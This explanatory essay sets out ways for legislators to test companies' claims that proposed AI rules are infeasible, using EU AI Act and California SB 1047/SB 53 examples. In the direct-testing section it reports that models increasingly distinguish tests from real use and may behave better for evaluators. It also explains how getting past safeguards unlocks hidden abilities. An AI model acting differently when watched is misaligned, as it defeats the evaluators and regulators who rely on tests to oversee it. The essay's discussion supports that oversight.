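If one company already does what a proposed rule requires, the rule isn't impossible to follow. Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues at Stanford looked for such companies in *Do Foundation Model Providers Comply with the Draft EU AI Act?*, published in June 2023, a day after the European Parliament adopted its draft of the AI Act. They took 22 requirements from the draft and kept the 12 they could assess from public information, which concerned training data, computing power, the model and its deployment. They wrote a scale from 0 to 4 for each requirement.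 Two researchers separately scored ten providers, and the whole team settled the final scores.

The two scorers had a Cohen's kappa of 0.74, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce. For example, if they would have agreed on 25% of the scores by chance, a kappa of 0.74 means they agreed on about 80%. The scores were therefore fairly consistent, but the scales still reflected the team's own reading of an unclear draft.

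Tech Brew (2023) and Axios' *Today's AI models flunk EU's draft rules, study finds* (2023) reported these totals:

| Provider | Score out of 48 |
|---|---|
| Hugging Face, for the open model BLOOM | 36 |
| Google, for PaLM 2 | 27 |
| OpenAI, for GPT-4 | 25 |
| Meta, for LLaMA | 21 |
| Anthropic | 7 |
| Aleph Alpha | 5 |

Bommasani and colleagues concluded that the draft was workable, though an opponent of the Act could have cited these totals as proof that it wasn't. They added up the higher of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's scores on each requirement and got 42. On most requirements, at least one of the two had already done most of what the researchers were looking for.

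This shows that companies could meet most of the duties separately, but not that one company could meet them all. Open developers did best on data and computing power, where the research group EleutherAI scored 19 out of 20. Closed developers did better on deployment, where Google scored 11 out of 12. Google could have described its training data without giving up control of its model, but Meta couldn't easily monitor copies of LLaMA on other people's computers. The combined score is therefore better evidence about closed developers than about open ones.

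The team also left out a few of the most substantive requirements because too little information was public and no standards existed. The study was therefore useful for judging duties to disclose information, but not the hardest duties to reduce risk. The researchers were not neutral. They wanted more transparency and, according to Stanford CRFM's *Foundation Models under the EU AI Act* (2024), later worked extensively with EU legislators. But they published a justification for every grade, so a company could dispute any it thought unfair.

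A newer study, *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026), graded five of the training-data summaries that the AI Act already required. Four passed, including those for Apertus and Hugging Face's SmolLM. The one that failed was for Phi, from Microsoft, the richest of these developers. By March 2026, OpenAI, Google and xAI had published no summaries. The sample is small, and Mozilla, which campaigns for an open internet, supported the research. Still, the study shows that Apertus was not the only small project able to publish an adequate summary.

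Researchers can also test the models instead of reviewing the paperwork. A project called COMPL-AI matches the Act's requirements to benchmarks, such as one that checks whether a model's answers stay the same after a trivial change to the question. But *Does Your Model Comply With the AI Act?* explains that the project sets no pass mark. It can therefore rank models but can't show whether any of them complies.

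Looking for companies that already comply takes little time. The Stanford team assigned 120 scores, each twice. If each scoring took half an hour, the work would take one person 120 hours, or three weeks. The method is least useful for new duties. Companies seldom do something expensive before a law requires it, so if none comply yet, it may be because none have tried.

### Ask scientists without a stake

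After vetoing SB 1047 in September 2024, Governor Newsom asked a group of experts to help California develop workable rules. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment led the group. The group's final report, in June 2025, recommended an approach it called "trust, but verify". The group endorsed no particular bill, but Senator Scott Wiener drew on its recommendations for SB 53, according to his office's *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*.

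Two of the three leaders had ties to industry. Li had publicly opposed SB 1047 and had founded World Labs, an AI company whose investors included Andreessen Horowitz. Chayes had worked at Microsoft for more than 20 years. These ties might have made the group more sympathetic to companies, so its support for outside verification carries more weight than the same advice from long-standing supporters of regulation.

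The group's evidence that AI's dangers were growing was less independent than its advice, because it came partly from what OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers had reported about their own models. Companies have some reason to hide dangerous capabilities, so their reports of them are fairly credible. But the experts had not measured the capabilities themselves, so an error in a company's tests could have carried over into the group's report.

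The EU has a permanent Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts to support enforcement, and its AI Office has appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as lead scientific adviser, as The Brussels Times reported. The panel can do more than give advice. Under the European Commission's *Article 91*, it can ask the Commission to demand information from a company. It can also issue a formal alert about a systemic risk, which lets the AI Office test the model itself, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

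It is hard to find 60 AI experts with no connection to the industry. Nur Ahmed and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2023 that about 70% of people who completed AI doctorates in 2020 took jobs in industry, compared with 21% in 2004. Many of those who stay in universities rely on companies for grants, computing power or jobs for their students.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how officials should judge whether an expert they appoint to test a model is independent. They must consider whether the expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with an AI company, and must take into account any contracts between the two over at least the previous 12 months. The expert must declare any interests, and the company whose model is being tested can object to the appointment.

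These checks should catch a consultant who worked for OpenAI last spring, but they may miss a professor who hopes to work there next year. They also do little to detect other kinds of bias. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, names Nicolas Moës as the panel's vice-chair. Moës has led The Future Society, a non-profit that supported SB 1047, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. That doesn't disqualify him, just as Li's company didn't disqualify her, but a legislator should know about both.

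An expert's independence also depends on the question. A professor with a Google grant may hesitate to call Google's safety tests poor, but she gains nothing by misstating how long a watermark takes to compute. A legislator can ask experts what they have tested or seen themselves and what they have only heard from a company. The legislator can also collect their answers in writing before they talk to one another, so that they don't influence each other's opinions.

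The main drawback of a panel is the time it takes. California's group took about nine months to finish its report, while a legislator may have a few weeks between an objection letter and a vote. A standing panel like the EU's can answer sooner, but only if the government set it up before the dispute began.

### Ask people inside the company

In September 2024, more than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies urged Newsom to sign SB 1047. Their employers included Meta, OpenAI and Google, according to Improve the News. They wrote that it was feasible and appropriate for frontier developers to test whether their most powerful models could cause severe harm, and to adopt reasonable safeguards. OpenAI and Meta had objected to the bill.

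The employees' claim was close to a statement against interest, because many AI workers own shares in their employer and publicly contradicting it can harm their careers. Some of the employees had probably also worked on the tests in question, unlike the policy staff who write most objection letters.

But the signatories chose to sign, just as the companies chose what to write. If the companies employed 5,000 researchers and engineers at the time, a hundred signatures would represent 2% of them, and the letter would not show what the other 98% thought. Some of the signatories had also left their jobs and might not have known about recent problems. They also gave a conclusion without the evidence for it. A legislator could have learned more by asking two of them how long a particular test took and how many people ran it.

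Confidentiality agreements limit what current and former employees of AI companies can say. In June 2024, a group of them published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", arguing that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight". The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted the letter at the start of its analysis of SB 1047. The bill would have barred developers from stopping employees who wanted to report suspected violations to the attorney general, or punishing those who did.

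SB 53 now protects employees who reveal evidence of critical risks or violations of the law. The EU opened a confidential whistleblower tool as its enforcement began, according to KIRO 7's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*.

These channels are cheap to run, but they are meant for reports of danger or lawbreaking. An engineer who knows that her company has exaggerated the difficulty of a proposed rule may have neither to report. The public learned about OpenAI's finished text watermark from people who spoke to a newspaper, not through an official channel. A legislative committee could fill this gap by inviting confidential comments from technical staff whenever a company calls a rule infeasible. It would still need to confirm where each person works and, because disgruntled employees can exaggerate too, ask for details that someone else can check.

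### Compel an answer

On 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Office gained the power to demand information from model providers, and it used that power within weeks. Published accounts differ on when it sent the first requests. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, gives 24 August, while Mondaq gives 29 August. The earlier date is more likely, because *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported on 26 August that more than 30 companies had already received them. Mätzler's firm also represents providers, so he may have seen the requests.

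The AI Office sent two sets of questions, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). In the first, it asked developers of the most advanced models how they protect the models against theft by people or other AI systems, how they monitor the models' use after release, what access they give outside evaluators, and whether they act on the evaluators' recommendations. The second set went to companies that hadn't published a training-data summary or taken part in informal talks with the office. These companies had to supply the summary and explain how they comply with copyright law.

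TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* reported that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said about 10 companies had received the safety questions and about 20 the copyright ones. Mondaq and Nemko Digital both wrote that more than 30 companies received the copyright questions, but that was probably the total for both sets. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) also gave a total of just over 30. So roughly 20 providers had to account for a missing summary.

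How much a company risks by not replying depends on the type of request. According to Mondaq, the AI Office can send companies whose AI systems it supervises either a simple request or a more formal one made by decision. But Article 91, which covers the models themselves, does not make this distinction.

| | Simple request about an AI system | Request by decision about an AI system | Article 91 request about a model |
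|---|---|---|---|
| Must the company reply? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Can it be fined for a false or misleading reply? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Can it be fined for an incomplete reply? | Apparently not | Yes | Yes |

A provider that ignored the Commission's August letters would be taking a serious risk, even though, as Mätzler reports, they were headed "Simple request for information". Under Article 91, a provider "shall supply" what the Commission asks for, and the European Commission's *Article 101* allows fines for failing to do so.

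A fine deters false answers only if someone might discover them. Suppose a company has an annual turnover of €20 billion, so its maximum fine is €600 million. If it thinks it has a 5% chance of being caught, it expects lying to cost at most €30 million, and some secrets are worth more than that. Employees who can report a false answer make the fine a better deterrent.

The wording of a question also affects how easily the answer can be checked. A developer asked "Can you comply with this rule?" can reply with an opinion, which is hard to prove false. "Send us every estimate your staff made of what this test would cost" is a request for documents that either exist or don't. The EPA made this kind of demand in its subpoena to Chrysler.

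The AI Office can demand information only to assess compliance with the AI Act, so it can't directly test a claim about a rule that legislators are still debating. A parliament or state legislature would have to use its own power to call witnesses and demand documents.

Demanding information also takes staff. Before enforcement began, 40 of the AI Office's 140 employees worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe, and the office has since been adding another 38. Partly for this reason, the office starts with informal talks, which the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes as its "first tool of choice". Talks are quicker than formal demands and may bring out more detail, but a company risks less by leaving something out.

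### Test the model directly

A regulator with access to a model can test what it can do instead of asking the developer. Until August 2026, European officials could do this only if the developer agreed. According to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*, the Commission held four or five meetings with Anthropic that spring about its Mythos model without getting access, while the British government's AI Security Institute had already tested it. OpenAI had meanwhile offered the Commission access to GPT-5.5 Cyber. Anthropic later offered Mythos to the EU's cybersecurity agency.

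When access is voluntary, the developer decides who tests and on what terms. Even in a friendly arrangement, testers can miss a great deal, depending on what the developer gives them.

| What the evaluator receives | What she can test | What she still can't see |
|---|---|---|
| The same online access as a customer | What the model does with its safeguards on | What it could do if someone got past them |
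| Online access to a version without safeguards | More of the model's underlying abilities | Abilities that further training would bring out |
| The weights | What the model does after fine-tuning, and the numbers inside it | Earlier versions, and how the company monitors use |
| The same access as the company's own engineers | Most of these, including internal records | Whatever she has no time to look for |

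Suppose a model can answer 80 of 100 dangerous questions, but its safeguards block 60 of those answers. An evaluator with the same access as a customer sees only the other 20 and may report that the model is fairly safe. Someone who gets past the safeguards or steals the weights can get all 80.

The Commission can now demand nearly all of this. Its implementing regulation allows access to source code, weights and everything the company's employees can reach. Officials can set a deadline and require the company to turn off any logging that would record what they test. This protects the Commission's test questions, much as the code of practice protects those of outside evaluators. The Commission is also building its own secure environments for testing advanced models, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

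Evaluators with more access still face problems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warned that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a model may behave better for an evaluator than for a customer. Models are also getting harder to assess. Virkkunen told TVN24 that good evaluations now need a very high level of expertise and enough time, and that the Commission had sent companies guidance on how outside evaluations should be done.

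Direct testing is the most expensive of these methods because it requires specialists, secure computers and weeks of work for each model. It is also useful for checking only some objections. For example, testing can show whether a safeguard slows a model down, but not whether a company could hire enough people to review its logs.

### Rebuild the estimate

Readers can often use arithmetic to check a claim that includes a figure. In November 2025 Trevor Wagener, chief economist of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. But about $561 billion of this was extra tax revenue he expected from faster AI adoption, Broadband Breakfast reported. The other $39 billion or so, 6.5% of the total, came from other sources.

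Federal taxes amount to roughly 17% of the American economy. To collect an extra $561 billion, the government would therefore need about $3.3 trillion of extra output:

$561 billion ÷ 0.17 = $3.3 trillion

Over ten years, that averages $330 billion a year, or about 1% of the current economy. The estimate therefore depends mostly on whether overriding state laws would make the American economy about 1% larger. Economists can compare a 1% gain with the effects of other policies, which makes it easier to judge than a figure of $600 billion.

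The next table shows how the total changes if Wagener is right about everything except the extra revenue.

| Share of the extra tax revenue that appears | Total gain through 2035 |
|---|---|
| All of it | $600 billion |
| Half | $320 billion |
| A tenth | $95 billion |
| None | $39 billion |

Overriding state laws could instead slow adoption if some of those laws make people more willing to use AI. A revenue loss 7% as large as Wagener's gain would cancel out the remaining $39 billion.

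Broadband Breakfast notes that the figure rests on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. Wagener found that states had introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131 of them. To test CCIA's assumptions, a legislator could start by asking how many of those 131 laws would change a company's decision to use AI. A law against sexual deepfakes, for example, is unlikely to stop a hospital from buying scheduling software. The estimate also covers only the federal budget, so it leaves out most of the harm that the state laws might prevent.

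This check takes an afternoon and no technical training. It can show that an estimate depends on one assumption, but not whether the assumption is true. The person rebuilding the figure can make mistakes, such as choosing the wrong tax share, so she should send her version to the trade group and ask it to correct her. If the group won't share its spreadsheet, she has good reason not to rely on its total.

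### Write the rule so that it tests the claim

When no check can settle a question before the vote, a legislature can pass the rule in a form that will later show who was right.

One way is to offer a waiver, which excuses a company from a duty if it can show that it can't comply. The Clean Air Act's one-year suspension worked like this. Applying should take some effort, so that companies that can comply don't all apply. Suppose compliance costs $5 million, and applying for a waiver costs $1 million because the company has to submit records of its attempts. A company that can comply saves money on average by applying only if its chance of success is above 20%, so officials can deter it by checking the records carefully enough to reject more than 80% of such applications. Waivers fail when officials lack the time or skill to check, because they will then tend to approve everything.

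Legislators can also phase a duty in. The June 2024 version of SB 1047 delayed compulsory audits until 2028. If that version had become law, anyone could have seen whether enough auditors appeared by then. But the public goes without the protection until the duty takes effect.

Phasing can also give companies a reason to argue for further delays. In June 2025, when the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models was still unfinished, technology companies wanted a "stop the clock" mechanism that would automatically postpone the AI Act's deadlines whenever supporting documents were late. Virkkunen said the Commission shouldn't rule out delaying parts of the Act if standards and guidelines weren't ready, according to LB.ua's *Єврокомісія допускає відтермінування частини положень закону ЄС про штучний інтелект* (2025).

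The duties for general-purpose models began that August anyway. The EU has since postponed the Act's separate rules for high-risk uses of AI until December 2027, and until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

Some of that delay may have been sensible, because a company can't follow a standard that doesn't exist. But if a late standard automatically postpones the law, anyone who helps write the standard, which often includes companies, can delay the law by writing slowly. Legislators can avoid this by including a simpler duty that applies if the standard is late. For example, the law could require a company to publish its own test method until an official one is ready.

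A review date gives the legislature a fixed time to correct its mistakes. SB 1047 provided for annual reviews of both its compute thresholds and developers' safety plans. A review is useful only if someone has collected evidence for it; otherwise the reviewer has to rely on the companies' word again. If companies have to record the hours and money they spend on a duty in its first year, the reviewer can compare those records with the companies' predictions.

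### From a letter to a decision

Suppose a state bill would require developers to check their AI agents' activity logs every week to discover incidents sooner. A developer writes that this is technically infeasible because its agents complete a million sessions a week. The vote is in three weeks, and the legislator's office has one aide, who has no technical training. The aide could check the claim as follows.

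1. **Day 1: isolate the claim.** The aide sets aside the letter's predictions and policy preferences, then rereads the bill. It doesn't say whether people must read every log or whether software can search them first. She drafts an amendment to allow software, because nobody could read a million logs a week.
2. **Day 2: write to the company.** She asks whether the amendment resolves the objection. If not, she wants to know what share of sessions the company's software currently flags as suspicious, how long a person takes to review one, and which engineer can answer questions. She gives the company ten days.
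3. **Days 3 to 5: look for someone who complies.** She checks whether the company has already promised to monitor its agents, perhaps in its own safety framework. She also asks two rival developers and a bank how they review their logs.
4. **Day 6: do the arithmetic.** She assumes that a reviewer needs five minutes per flagged session, works 40 hours a week and costs $100 an hour.

| Share of sessions flagged | Sessions to review each week | Reviewers needed | Cost per year |
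|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 2 | $0.4 million |
| 0.5% | 5,000 | 10 | $2.2 million |
| 2% | 20,000 | 42 | $8.7 million |

5. **Days 7 to 12: ask three specialists one question.** The table shows that the cost depends mostly on the share of sessions flagged. She asks each specialist, separately and in writing, what share a competent system would flag. She also asks whether they have run such a system themselves and who funds their work. At $1,500 each for a day's work, this costs $4,500.
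6. **Day 13: compare the answers.** The company replies that its software flags 2%, but doesn't include the records she asked for. Two specialists who have run similar systems say 0.1% to 0.5%. The third, who hasn't, says that she can't tell.
7. **Day 15: decide.** The aide advises the legislator to treat the objection as a claim about cost, probably between $0.4 million and $2.2 million a year. They keep the weekly check, add the amendment on software and start the duty in 12 months. A company can get a six-month waiver if it submits its flagging records and shows what it has tried. After two years, the state will compare the companies' actual costs with the table.

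If the specialists had agreed with the company's 2%, the legislator could have limited the weekly check to agents with internet access. If they had said that no software could reliably pick out suspicious sessions, the company would have been right that the check was infeasible, and she should have dropped it.
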